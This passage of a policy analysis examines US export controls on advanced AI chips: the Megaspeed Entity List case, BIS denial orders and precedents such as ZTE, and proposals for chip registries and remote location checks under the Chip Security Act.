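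Two years later, BIS added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the list after determining that they were acting contrary to US security and foreign policy interests. It also introduced new controls on advanced computing and chip-making equipment. In January 2025 it listed another 14 companies in China and two in Singapore on grounds of security or foreign policy (PolicyRisk, *Additions to the Entity List*, 2025).

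BIS added 82 entities, 53 of them in China, to the Entity List in two rules. One aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 82 More Entities*, was to limit China's ability to acquire and develop high-performance computing for military use. In the 2022 and supercomputing cases, the stated concern was chiefly what China's armed forces might do with the technology, whereas in Megaspeed's case it was that a company outside China might pass chips on.

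### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power for training AI models. It began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games company, and became one of Nvidia's largest customers. The Commerce and Justice departments gave the official account of the investigation in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November.

Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

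The two departments did not disclose what the agents found, whether any chips were missing or why the company stayed off the Entity List. Press reports at the time of the listing mentioned no criminal charges against Megaspeed.

BIS filed the listing on 23 November 2026. It named seven companies, which Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) sets out by country:

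- *Singapore:* Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions.
- *Malaysia:* MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International.
- *Thailand:* Megaspeed (Thailand).

BIS has suspended until January 2027 a rule that would extend listings to majority-owned affiliates, so it had to name each company. Each entry covers all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial for licence applications. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting, or would divert, advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses. It did not assert that any diversion had taken place, and it identified no chips, customers or sites. Such a risk is enough under the legal test, but the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

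Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex as part of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, although the rule names no parent company. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that investigations were continuing and that his country did not want companies to use it to get around American controls.

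### Why the listing took so long

Seventeen months passed between the end-use check and the listing. The delay became a public dispute in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over personal conduct that included a relationship with Alice Huang. According to ChinaTechNews's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce, saying that other departments had pushed for a listing but "Commerce had the pen". Senator Pete Ricketts said that State, the Treasury and the Defense Department had supported listing the company.

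The news site Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the matter at a White House meeting. Commerce says this never happened (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). President Trump defended Lutnick, saying that Lutnick had been careful not to upset China. House Democrats have since asked for records to establish whether officials mishandled the investigation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

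If State, the Treasury and Defense all wanted the listing, they had three of the five votes. But Commerce can delay a listing at two points even when a majority supports it. The 30-day limit starts only when the chair circulates a proposal, and the rules set no deadline for circulating one. They also set no deadline for BIS to publish a listing the committee has approved. In their reported remarks, neither Bessent nor Ricketts said whether a department had formally proposed listing Megaspeed or whether the committee had voted, so it is unclear where the case stalled. A bill that Ricketts introduced shortly before the listing would have made Commerce decide within 30 days and impose restrictions in the meantime.

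Part of the delay came from a halt in all additions to the list. Koren and Spicher (2026) calculate in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It stopped after October 2025. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had met that month and eased their trade dispute, and Commerce then paused export-control actions affecting China. Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, cites a Reuters report that Megaspeed's addition was the first since then. The gap lasted 411 days, enough time for about eleven sets of additions at the earlier pace.

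This pause fits Trump's explanation, but it does not account for the delay in the summer of 2025. BIS was still adding companies, including 32 in *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) in September and 26 in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) in October. Officials may have been waiting for the results of the check and the criminal investigation. But the criminal case was still open when BIS acted, and secrecy was a weak reason to wait because Megaspeed already knew it was under investigation. Unless important evidence arrived later, the committee could probably have met the "significant risk" test in 2025.

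### What the listing added

By the time of the listing, Megaspeed's main supplier had refused to sell to it for well over a year. The rule that took effect on 19 November had also just begun to require a licence for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where all seven companies are based. The table shows what changed for anyone who wanted to supply Megaspeed.

| Item | Before 19 November 2026 | From 19 November | After the listing |
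|---|---|---|---|
| New H200 servers for Singapore | No licence, unless the buyer was restricted for another reason | Licence, with case-by-case review | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| The same servers for a site in Japan | No licence, unless the buyer was restricted for another reason | No change | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Ordinary American spare parts, such as power supplies | Usually no licence | No change | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
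| Weaker chips made abroad with little American content | Usually no licence | No change | Probably still no licence |

The listing made refusal of a licence for new AI servers in Singapore probable rather than just possible. It made a greater difference in other countries and for ordinary goods. Stanciuc notes that listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run, so the listing may slowly reduce the capacity of Megaspeed's existing data centres. If Apex's ultimate parent is Alibaba, however, Apex already needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, and the listing mainly extended that requirement to everything else subject to the EAR.

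Nvidia's decision was also a private one that it could have reversed at any time. It did not bind rival chip makers, and a reseller with Nvidia servers in stock might never have heard of it. As late as November 2026, Nvidia's own directory still named Megaspeed as a cloud partner, according to Faisal. After the listing, any supplier that checks its customers against the government's lists will find Megaspeed there.

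A listing is also easier to enforce than a ban on diversion, because investigators need only show that a supplier sold to a named company without a licence. Koren and Spicher found that six of the first seven export enforcement actions of 2026 arose from Entity List violations. An earlier listing would have given investigators this simpler case against anyone who supplied Megaspeed during the seventeen months. The joint statement does not indicate whether anyone did.

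Some specialists doubted whether Megaspeed's listing covered chips made abroad. Many earlier entries for AI chip buyers carried a footnote that extends the licence requirement to products made abroad with American technology, but BIS left it out of Megaspeed's entry. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS could block AI chip sales to the company at all without the footnote. BIS replied that sales of advanced chips to Megaspeed were unlawful "even if the chips are produced outside the United States".

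BIS appears to be right about advanced chips. These come under the EAR through the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule, so an entry that covers "all items subject to the EAR" includes them without any footnote. Less powerful chips do not always come under the EAR, a gap that Shilov (2026) points out in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. They are a poor substitute for advanced chips in training large models, but a data centre could still use them.

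The listing also leaves Megaspeed with the chips it has. It may keep using and renting out those it acquired lawfully, within the new limits on Chinese customers. An Entity List entry applies when the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user of the goods. If Megaspeed sells its used servers to an unlisted firm in Malaysia, the listing adds nothing to the ordinary licence requirement for that sale, because Megaspeed is the seller. BIS has to issue a denial order to forbid a company from dealing in controlled goods at all.

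## Issuing an order that denies export privileges

BIS can issue a temporary denial order to prevent a violation it considers imminent. It can also deny export privileges after a court has convicted someone of certain crimes, or as a penalty for breaking the export rules. The eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* treats temporary orders and denials after a conviction as precautions, along with the revocation of licences. Denial as a penalty comes under section 764.3 of the EAR, which also covers fines.

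The procedures differ a good deal. The table's information on temporary orders and denials after a conviction comes from eCFR's *Temporary denials*, as it stood in July 2026, and BIS's *Administrative action denying export privileges*.

| | Temporary order | Denial after a conviction | Denial as a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement | The head of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, after consulting the licensing side | The Under Secretary who runs BIS, on a judge's recommendation; usually the Assistant Secretary if the company settles |
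| What BIS must show | An imminent violation | A conviction under one of the listed statutes | A violation, on the balance of probabilities; in a settlement, the company's consent |
| Hearing beforehand | None | Normally written comments only | Yes, unless the company settles |
| Longest term | 180 days | 10 years from the conviction | No fixed maximum |
| Renewal | Any number of times, for 180 days or, if there is a pattern of violations, up to a year | None | None |
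| Appeal | To an administrative law judge, then the Under Secretary | To the Under Secretary | To a federal court; a company that settles normally gives up this right |

### Temporary orders

BIS investigators ask for a temporary order without telling the suspect, and an official of the same agency decides whether to issue it. The investigators must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. A violation counts as imminent if a shipment is about to leave or if the violation is simply likely to happen at some point. BIS can show that likelihood with past conduct that was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur, rather than technical or negligent.

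The case for a temporary order would therefore be weak against a distributor that misread the rules and sent ten servers to Malaysia without a licence, but strong against one that relabelled ten servers as office computers, even if nobody knew when its next shipment would leave.

Until August 2023, each renewal could last no more than 180 days. BIS (2023) then added the one-year renewal for repeated or continuing violations. BIS has renewed its order against Russia's Ural Airlines several times. BIS must request a renewal at least 20 days before the order expires, and the company must normally object at least seven days before. For example, a 180-day order issued on 1 March expires on 28 August, so BIS must request a renewal by 8 August and the company must normally object by 21 August. If BIS waits until 8 August, the company has 13 days to gather its evidence. The company can insist on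 a hearing, but it has no general right to see BIS's documents.

The company can also appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes between agencies and the people they regulate. The judge has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary then has five more to decide. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the Under Secretary needs only "reason to believe" that it is required. In 2024 Alexey Sumchenko appealed against a temporary order that named him and three companies. The judge recommended dismissing the appeal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted the recommendation.

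An order from February 2025 shows the kind of evidence that BIS collects. It named the Florida freight company Apelsin, its head, Kirill Gordei, and five foreign companies. According to the order (Federal Register, 2025), Gordei used false invoices in August 2023 to send a laboratory instrument to Moscow through Türkiye. The export papers listed a company in Uzbekistan as the recipient, but customs data showed that the instrument entered Russia in September. American officials detained three later shipments. In all, BIS investigated eight exports or attempted exports worth about $1.2 million.

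Apelsin usually hired other American freight companies to handle the exports, so its name did not appear on the papers. A public order was a sensible response because it warned those companies not to work with Gordei. But BIS issued the order about 17 months after the instrument left and more than nine months after a grand jury had indicted him. Although the procedure can be quick, gathering the evidence for an order is often slow.

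BIS can act before prosecutors do. According to BIS (2007), it issued a temporary order on 12 May 2006 against a person who had supplied Chinese developers of cruise missiles. A grand jury indicted that person 12 days later.

### Denial after a conviction, and denial as a penalty

After a conviction, BIS does not have to prove the offence again. It considers how serious the crime was, what sentence the court imposed and whether the offender has taken corrective measures. It then decides whether to deny export privileges, and for how long.

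On 13 March 2025, a federal court in Texas convicted Richard Shih of conspiring to export American goods to Chinese companies on the Entity List. The court sentenced him to 60 months of probation. That December, BIS's *Order Denying Export Privileges* (2025) took away his export privileges for the maximum term, ten years from the conviction, which ends in March 2035. BIS also revoked any licences in which he had an interest. For a trader who stays out of prison, the ban could well be a heavier punishment than probation.

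If a company contests the charges, BIS has to prove a violation before an administrative law judge to impose denial as a penalty. Most companies settle first, often before BIS has formally charged them. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, for example, followed a charging letter that BIS had proposed but not issued.

A settlement can include a denial order that BIS suspends for a probation period. The company keeps exporting during that period, but if it breaks the terms, BIS can activate the order without proving another illegal export. BIS gives the company notice, and the official who signed the original order decides how much opportunity the company has to respond.

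### What the order forbids

Most denial orders use the standard wording in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 764*. The denied person may not apply for or use a licence. It also may not negotiate, order, buy, receive, use, sell, store, transport, finance or service goods in a transaction the order covers, or benefit from such a transaction in any way.

Other people may not supply the denied person with anything subject to the EAR, or help it obtain American exports, for example by lending it money. They may not buy exported American goods from it or help anyone else do so. They may not install, maintain, repair, modify or test such goods for it. Anyone who breaks these terms violates the EAR.

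BIS can extend an order to "related persons", who are connected to the denied person through ownership, control, a position of responsibility or other business ties. It must show that they are related and that including them would prevent evasion, but not that they have done anything wrong. It normally gives them notice and a chance to object, but it can include them in a temporary order without warning. A related person may appeal against its own inclusion but may not contest the renewal of the temporary order. If a denied trader's business partner opens a new company to carry on the trade, BIS can add that company without proving a new violation involving chips.

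A denial order differs most clearly from an Entity List entry when the suspect company is the seller. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has imported 40 H200 servers from the United States and agrees to sell them to a Japanese company for a data centre in Osaka. Such a sale to Japan normally needs no licence.

| Participant | If the seller is on the Entity List | If the seller is under a denial order |
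|---|---|---|
| Malaysian seller | May sell and ship the servers | May not even negotiate the sale |
| Japanese buyer | May buy them | May not buy them |
| Bank that lends the buyer the money | May finance the purchase | May not finance it |
| Freight company | May carry the servers | May not carry them |
| Technician who tests them before shipment | May test them, but needs a licence to supply the seller with American parts | May not test them |

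As with Megaspeed's used servers, the listing does not affect the sale. A diverter profits by reselling chips, so a ban on selling can matter more than a ban on buying, especially if the diverter already has a large stock of servers. Read literally, the order would even forbid the Malaysian company to keep using the servers, although BIS would find that hard to check from Washington.

A denial order also leaves less room for exceptions than a listing does. A supplier can apply for a licence to sell to a listed company, but a denial order has no ordinary application procedure. BIS can still authorise particular dealings, though in the Gordei order it mentioned this possibility only for flight safety.

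The standard wording dates from 1996 and is an imperfect fit for chips made in Taiwan. The ban on supplying a denied company covers everything subject to the EAR, including a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. But the ban on buying from the company covers only goods that have been exported from the United States. If the 40 servers had never been in the United States, the Japanese buyer might not violate the ban on buying. The seller would still violate the order, and the buyer could be liable for knowingly helping it. BIS may depart from the standard terms, so it could remove this doubt in an order against a chip trader.

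### The ZTE case

The best-known denial order is the one against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. ZTE had supplied Iran and North Korea with equipment containing American parts, without the required licences, and had misled investigators about it. BIS put the company on the Entity List in March 2016, but within weeks it issued a temporary licence that let American suppliers continue supplying ZTE, and it repeatedly extended that licence while the two sides negotiated.

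In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion from the Commerce, Justice and Treasury departments. BIS suspended $300 million of this, leaving $892 million to pay. It also suspended a seven-year denial of export privileges, on condition that ZTE kept to the agreement. BIS then removed the company from the Entity List.

The arrangement failed over staff discipline. ZTE had told the US government that it had dismissed four senior employees and would punish 35 others by cutting their bonuses or reprimanding them. In March 2018 it admitted that it had dismissed the four but had not punished the others. BIS concluded that ZTE had lied during both the negotiations and its probation. On 15 April, BIS activated the denial order for the full seven years because of these false statements, not because of a new illegal shipment.

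ZTE, which employed about 75,000 people, depended on American companies for phone processors, optical components and software, and could not replace them quickly. On 9 May, 24 days after BIS activated the order, the company announced that its main operations had ceased.

Four days later, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, that he had instructed the Commerce Department to arrange it, and that too many Chinese jobs had been lost. In June ZTE accepted a replacement settlement. It paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the new terms. It also had to replace its board and senior management within 30 days, and to pay for a compliance team that BIS would choose and that would report to BIS for ten years. BIS also imposed a new ten-year denial order, suspended for the same period.

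BIS lifted the active order on 13 July, after ZTE had put the money in escrow. The order was meant to last seven years and had been in force for 89 days. The Senate had voted in June to restore the ban as part of a defence bill, but Congress dropped that provision from the final version.

The ZTE case shows that a denial order can stop a very large manufacturer within weeks, without a court judgment, if the manufacturer needs a constant supply of American parts. It is weaker evidence of how well an order would work against chip diversion. An order would probably affect a data-centre operator more slowly, because its existing chips would keep working, and a small trader might start again under another name. Comparing the order with ZTE's Entity List listing also somewhat understates what the list can do, because BIS had softened the listing with a temporary licence before it could do much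 damage.

The reversal was a political decision that Trump made during trade negotiations with China, and the law allowed him to make it. ZTE had not won an appeal, and BIS had not withdrawn its finding that the company had lied. ZTE still paid heavily, and the second settlement gave BIS much closer supervision of the company than the first. But another company backed by a powerful government could reasonably expect a long denial to be negotiable.

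### The Cadence and Applied Materials settlements

In two large recent cases, BIS did not immediately deny export privileges but kept the option of doing so later. Cadence, which makes chip design software, settled in July 2025 after supplying a Chinese customer. According to BIS, Cadence had reason to know that the customer was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Applied Materials settled in February 2026 over machines it had sent to China through South Korea. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* identifies the recipient as SMIC, a major Chinese chip manufacturer on the Entity List.

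| | Cadence | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 61, which Cadence admitted | 56, which BIS alleged |
| BIS penalty | $95.3 million, with half suspended pending payment of the criminal fine | About $252.5 million, the legal maximum |
| Audits | Two | Two |
| Denial of export privileges | None; BIS may impose it if Cadence fails to pay or complete the audits | Three years, which BIS suspended |

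DLA Piper (2025) put Cadence's combined payments, including those in the criminal case, at more than $140 million. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Cadence must comply with the settlement to receive or keep any export privileges. Under the Applied Materials settlement, as Arnold & Porter (2026) describe it, the denial already exists and BIS can activate it if the company does not meet its obligations. Both companies can go on exporting as long as they comply, so the practical difference is small.

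Applied Materials received the stronger threat, which is a little surprising. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed technology to organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military, whereas compliance staff at Applied Materials had, by BIS's account, applied the wrong legal test. BIS may have threatened Cadence less severely because Cadence had also pleaded guilty in a criminal case, so BIS was not the only agency punishing it.

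Both companies also sell to many customers who have done nothing wrong. A three-year denial order against Applied Materials would have stopped its exports to chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea, including plants that make chips for American companies. Such a ban would be hard to justify for $126 million of illegal sales, and the company presumably knows this. A suspended order is a more credible threat against a firm whose customers could easily buy elsewhere.

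Bosch had reported its own violations before it settled in June 2026 over its sales to Huawei. Its penalty was half the value of the transactions, whereas Applied Materials paid twice the value of its own. BIS's announcement of the settlement in *News and Updates* mentions no denial order, active or suspended.

### Has BIS used a denial order against chip diverters?

No denial order in an advanced-chip diversion case had come to light by early December 2026. BIS announced none in its news releases between late July 2025 and mid-November 2026, and Miller & Chevalier mention none in their review of enforcement up to mid-2026. Neither source is a complete record, and an order against a little-known trader could have escaped notice, because BIS publishes denial orders in the Federal Register without always announcing them elsewhere. It issued no news release about Shih, for example.

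BIS could use the power against defendants such as Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global. According to the Justice Department, both pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Convictions of this kind can lead to a ten-year denial, though the Shih case suggests that BIS may take many months to issue one. More orders are likely as the current prosecutions end, but they will come years after the chips have gone.

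A temporary order would come earlier. In the November 2026 rule, BIS threatened something similar, naming "temporary export prohibitions" as a possible consequence for foreign persons involved in evading the controls.

### Choosing between an order, a listing and a prosecution

The best tool depends mostly on what investigators know and how soon the chips will move. If they learn, for example, that a trader in Malaysia has told a freight company to relabel 50 servers and send them to Hong Kong next week, the case for a temporary order is strong. BIS can issue one without a vote by other departments. Under the order, the freight company would break the law by carrying the servers, and the trader could not lawfully sell them to anyone else.

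If investigators know only that the trader is four months old and has no obvious customers, they will struggle to show that a violation is imminent. They may still have enough evidence to add the trader to the Entity List, which requires only a significant risk. A listing also has no expiry date, so BIS does not have to justify it again every six months. But a listing would leave the trader free to sell whatever it already has.

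Waiting for a prosecution makes more sense when investigators want to find the people behind the trader. A temporary order is public and must describe the expected violation, although BIS may word it to protect an investigation. Once it is published, the trader will probably stop using the same telephone numbers and bank accounts. In the Hsu case, the court documents were initially under seal, which let investigators keep the guilty pleas secret.

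Prosecutors can also have people imprisoned and chips confiscated, which BIS cannot do with a denial order. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used a fake property company in Tampa as a front for smuggling. The government is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200 chips from one of the shipments that officers stopped, but prosecutors told the court that 400 older A100 chips had already reached China. Prosecutors must also meet a higher standard of proof, and a defendant who stays abroad may never appear in court.

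The Tampa company was American, so it could not go on the Entity List, and BIS would have needed a temporary order to stop it from trading before a trial. Temporary orders may be most useful in chip cases for stopping such companies, because much of the hardware is first bought from an American supplier, and a supplier that checks its customers would find the front company's name among those denied export privileges.

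BIS could also combine the tools by using a temporary order to stop a foreign company from trading at once, then adding the company to the Entity List while the order is in force. The order lasts 180 days, and the End-User Review Committee normally has 30 days to vote on a listing. If prosecutors were ready to make arrests, the order could take effect on the same day, since the arrests would reveal the investigation anyway.

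Whether a temporary denial order would have worked against Megaspeed depends on what agents found at its premises in June 2025. If chips were missing and the company had lied about them, BIS could have sought an order within days. If the agents found only suspicious customers, adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have been more suitable, because a temporary order would have disrupted a cloud business on weak evidence. Other departments vote on the Entity List, but only the Commerce Department can issue a denial order, so they could not have used one to get around Commerce if it was reluctant to act.

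## Using chip registry data to find diversion

Officials can choose between these measures only if they know chips have gone missing. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce had to ask Nvidia for its sales records because the US government keeps no general list of who holds which chips. A chip registry would link each chip's serial number to its holder and location, and the parties to each transfer would update it.

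### Records that exist now

Much of the information already exists in someone's records. The table draws largely on Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a paper on checks that BIS could introduce within about a year.

| Record | Who holds it | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export declaration | The exporter; BIS, customs and the Census Bureau can see it | Each declared shipment from the United States | Shipments that start in another country |
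| Licence application | BIS | The chips, the named parties and the intended use | Sales that needed no licence, or for which nobody sought one |
| Reports under licence conditions | BIS | Deliveries or remote users, if the licence requires it | Licences without such conditions |
| Monthly reports on exempt sales to American-owned buyers | BIS, from suppliers | Exempt sales in the five countries added in November 2026 | Sales in other countries |
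| Serial numbers | Chip and server makers | The hardware and usually its first buyer | Later buyers |
| Delivery and stock records | Distributors, resellers, carriers and warehouses | Who received the goods, and when | A single place to search them |
| Warranty and repair records | Makers and repair firms | Who returned a chip, and from where | Chips that never fail, and holders who avoid the maker |

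Most of these records describe shipments, whereas an investigator wants to know which chips a data centre has today. If BIS licenses 400 chips for a Malaysian data centre in March and 600 in September, BIS's files will still show 1,000 after the data centre has sold 300 of them. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but BIS does require them from data centres with validated end-user status, which must also report twice a year.

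The records are also best at the start of the chain, where diversion is least likely. Nvidia sells some chips directly to customers and others through server makers, distributors and resellers. The few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell mostly to resellers, which are numerous and often small firms outside the United States.

The November 2026 rule should improve the information on ownership. BIS now expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip plants to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Two buyers that look unrelated may have the same owner, but if they use different suppliers, the link may go unnoticed because nobody compares the two suppliers' files.

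Warranty records are useful because a holder who wants a free replacement has to reveal the chip's serial number. But they will expose few diverted chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a holder of 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, and someone with smuggled chips would probably not make a warranty claim.

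### Proposals for a registry

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) contains an early proposal for a registry of AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald now propose a version in which BIS would set up a central register of serial numbers and owners and pick chips from it at random. The holders would have to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours, where staff would check each chip against its record and return it.

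The short deadline would make it hard for holders to fetch a chip from another country first. They would have to use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, so that they could not easily send the chip from somewhere else. BIS could lend them a replacement in the meantime. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake, so the paper suggests starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

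*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes building the register through licensing, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any expected transfers. Companies with a good compliance record might be exempt if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. Officials would also verify the disposal of chips declared broken or obsolete, because holders could otherwise report diverted chips as scrapped.

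*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a global chip registry in a plan for halting dangerous AI training runs. That registry would have to cover nearly every large holder in the world, including those in China. A registry for finding diversion can be smaller because it needs only the chips that come under US rules.

### The Chip Security Act

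Congress may soon give Commerce explicit authority to keep a registry. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from the Office of Rep. Huizenga, was mainly about tracking and gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips. Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted on-site audits and certifications by American companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised bill in March 2026.

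In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a periodic audit, a periodic statement by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or a remote location check. Commerce could vary the mechanism by region and company.

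Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce "may" keep a record of covered chips that includes each chip's location and current end user. It may also require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips to supply this information. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record is optional. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the worry is reasonable because another duty became optional during drafting. The March text, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to make companies report failed checks to BIS, whereas the June text only allows the rule to do so.

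The June text also does not cover chips inside the United States. In the Florida smuggling case, the alleged front company was in Tampa. A registry that begins at the border would have no entry for chips that left the country under false papers. To show that those chips were missing, it would need the makers' serial numbers from the factory onwards.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the House's final version includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on course to pass the bill within days. Congress had not passed it by 9 December. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law at the end of 2026, the main requirement might not apply until the end of 2027.

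### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A registry entry records where a chip should be. A remote check can test the entry without a site visit by measuring how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that is unique to it and sends it back.
3. The server confirms the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
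4. The server converts the time taken into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip delay.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the registry lists the chip as being across the strait in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Even a perfectly straight radio link, which is faster than fibre, would take about 17. A reply after 5 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a reply after 40 could come from Shenzhen or from Johor over a slow network.

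A holder can easily add delay, for example by sending traffic by a longer route. This makes the result inconclusive but cannot show that a smuggled chip is where it should be, so BIS should treat a slow reply as a reason to ask questions. Making a distant chip look near is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre lines can do it. This is a danger mainly if the check infers distance from typical delays on the public internet. An attacker who controls a landmark server can falsify the measurement, and one who extracts a chip's secret key could answer for it from anywhere.

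Hendrycks and colleagues put the accuracy of such checks at tens to hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, though perhaps not near a border. The checks cannot identify the building or the owner. If the data centre in Johor sells its servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the next street, the chips will still pass. The checks also don't work while chips are in a crate or a warehouse, because the chips have to be switched on and connected.

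The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

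Engineers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. A basic check is therefore clearly feasible, but it is much less certain how well one would resist a smuggler with money and good engineers.

### A minimal record

A registry does not need to hold much to be useful. The following fields would probably be enough to detect most discrepancies.

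| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Chip | Serial number, model (H200) and the public code for checking its signature |
| Server | Serial number of the server that contains it |
| Holder | Company A in Malaysia; ultimate parent, Company B in Singapore |
| Site | Street address of the data centre in Johor |
| Permission | Licence number, or the exemption that applies |
| Last transfer | 3 March 2027, from Distributor C; both parties confirmed it |
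| Last check | 10 June 2027, remote location check, passed |
| Status | In use (or in transit, in storage, under repair, scrapped) |

The chip and the server need separate numbers because a holder can take the chips out and leave the server's case in the rack. The ultimate parent matters because of the headquarters test. The record does not show what the chips compute or for whom, so it would not reveal a Chinese customer renting them remotely.

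### From an alert to an end-use check

Suppose the registry lists 40 servers with 320 H200s at the site in Johor. A repair firm in Hong Kong asks the manufacturer for a part and quotes the serial number of one of those servers. The manufacturer's system compares the request with the registry and sends BIS an alert.

An analyst first looks for an innocent explanation, such as a mistyped digit or a server that the holder sent away for repair without updating its status. The analyst asks the holder what happened, asks the distributor for its delivery papers, and requests a location check on the other 39 servers. Meanwhile, a supplier that knows of the problem has a "red flag" and must look into it before shipping anything more to this customer.

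BIS should not refuse anything based on the alert alone, because diverters are probably a small minority of buyers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 buyers divert chips, and an alert system catches 90% of the diverters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest buyers. It would flag 18 diverters and 49 honest buyers.

- *Diverters flagged:* 90% of 20 is 18.
- *Honest buyers flagged:* 5% of 980 is 49.
- *Share of flagged buyers who divert:* 18 ÷ (18 + 49) = 27%.

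Although the system is rather accurate, 49 of the 67 buyers it flags are honest. Refusing all 67 would cut off those 49 to stop 18 diverters. Visiting all 67 is much more sensible, and would add less than 4% to the number of post-shipment checks officials carried out in fiscal year 2025.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of diverters, which nobody knows. If only 5 of the 1,000 buyers divert, the share of flagged buyers who are diverters falls to about 8%. Under the original assumption, if the analyst's inquiry is as accurate as the alert and makes unrelated mistakes, about 16 diverters and 2 or 3 honest buyers remain under suspicion, which raises the share to 87%. The mistakes may well be related, however, because an honest company with careless bookkeeping could trigger the alert and then fail to find its delivery papers.

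In Johor, 28 of the other servers respond promptly and 11 do not respond. The holder blames a network fault. BIS now has good reason to send officials to the site.

### How many chips to check

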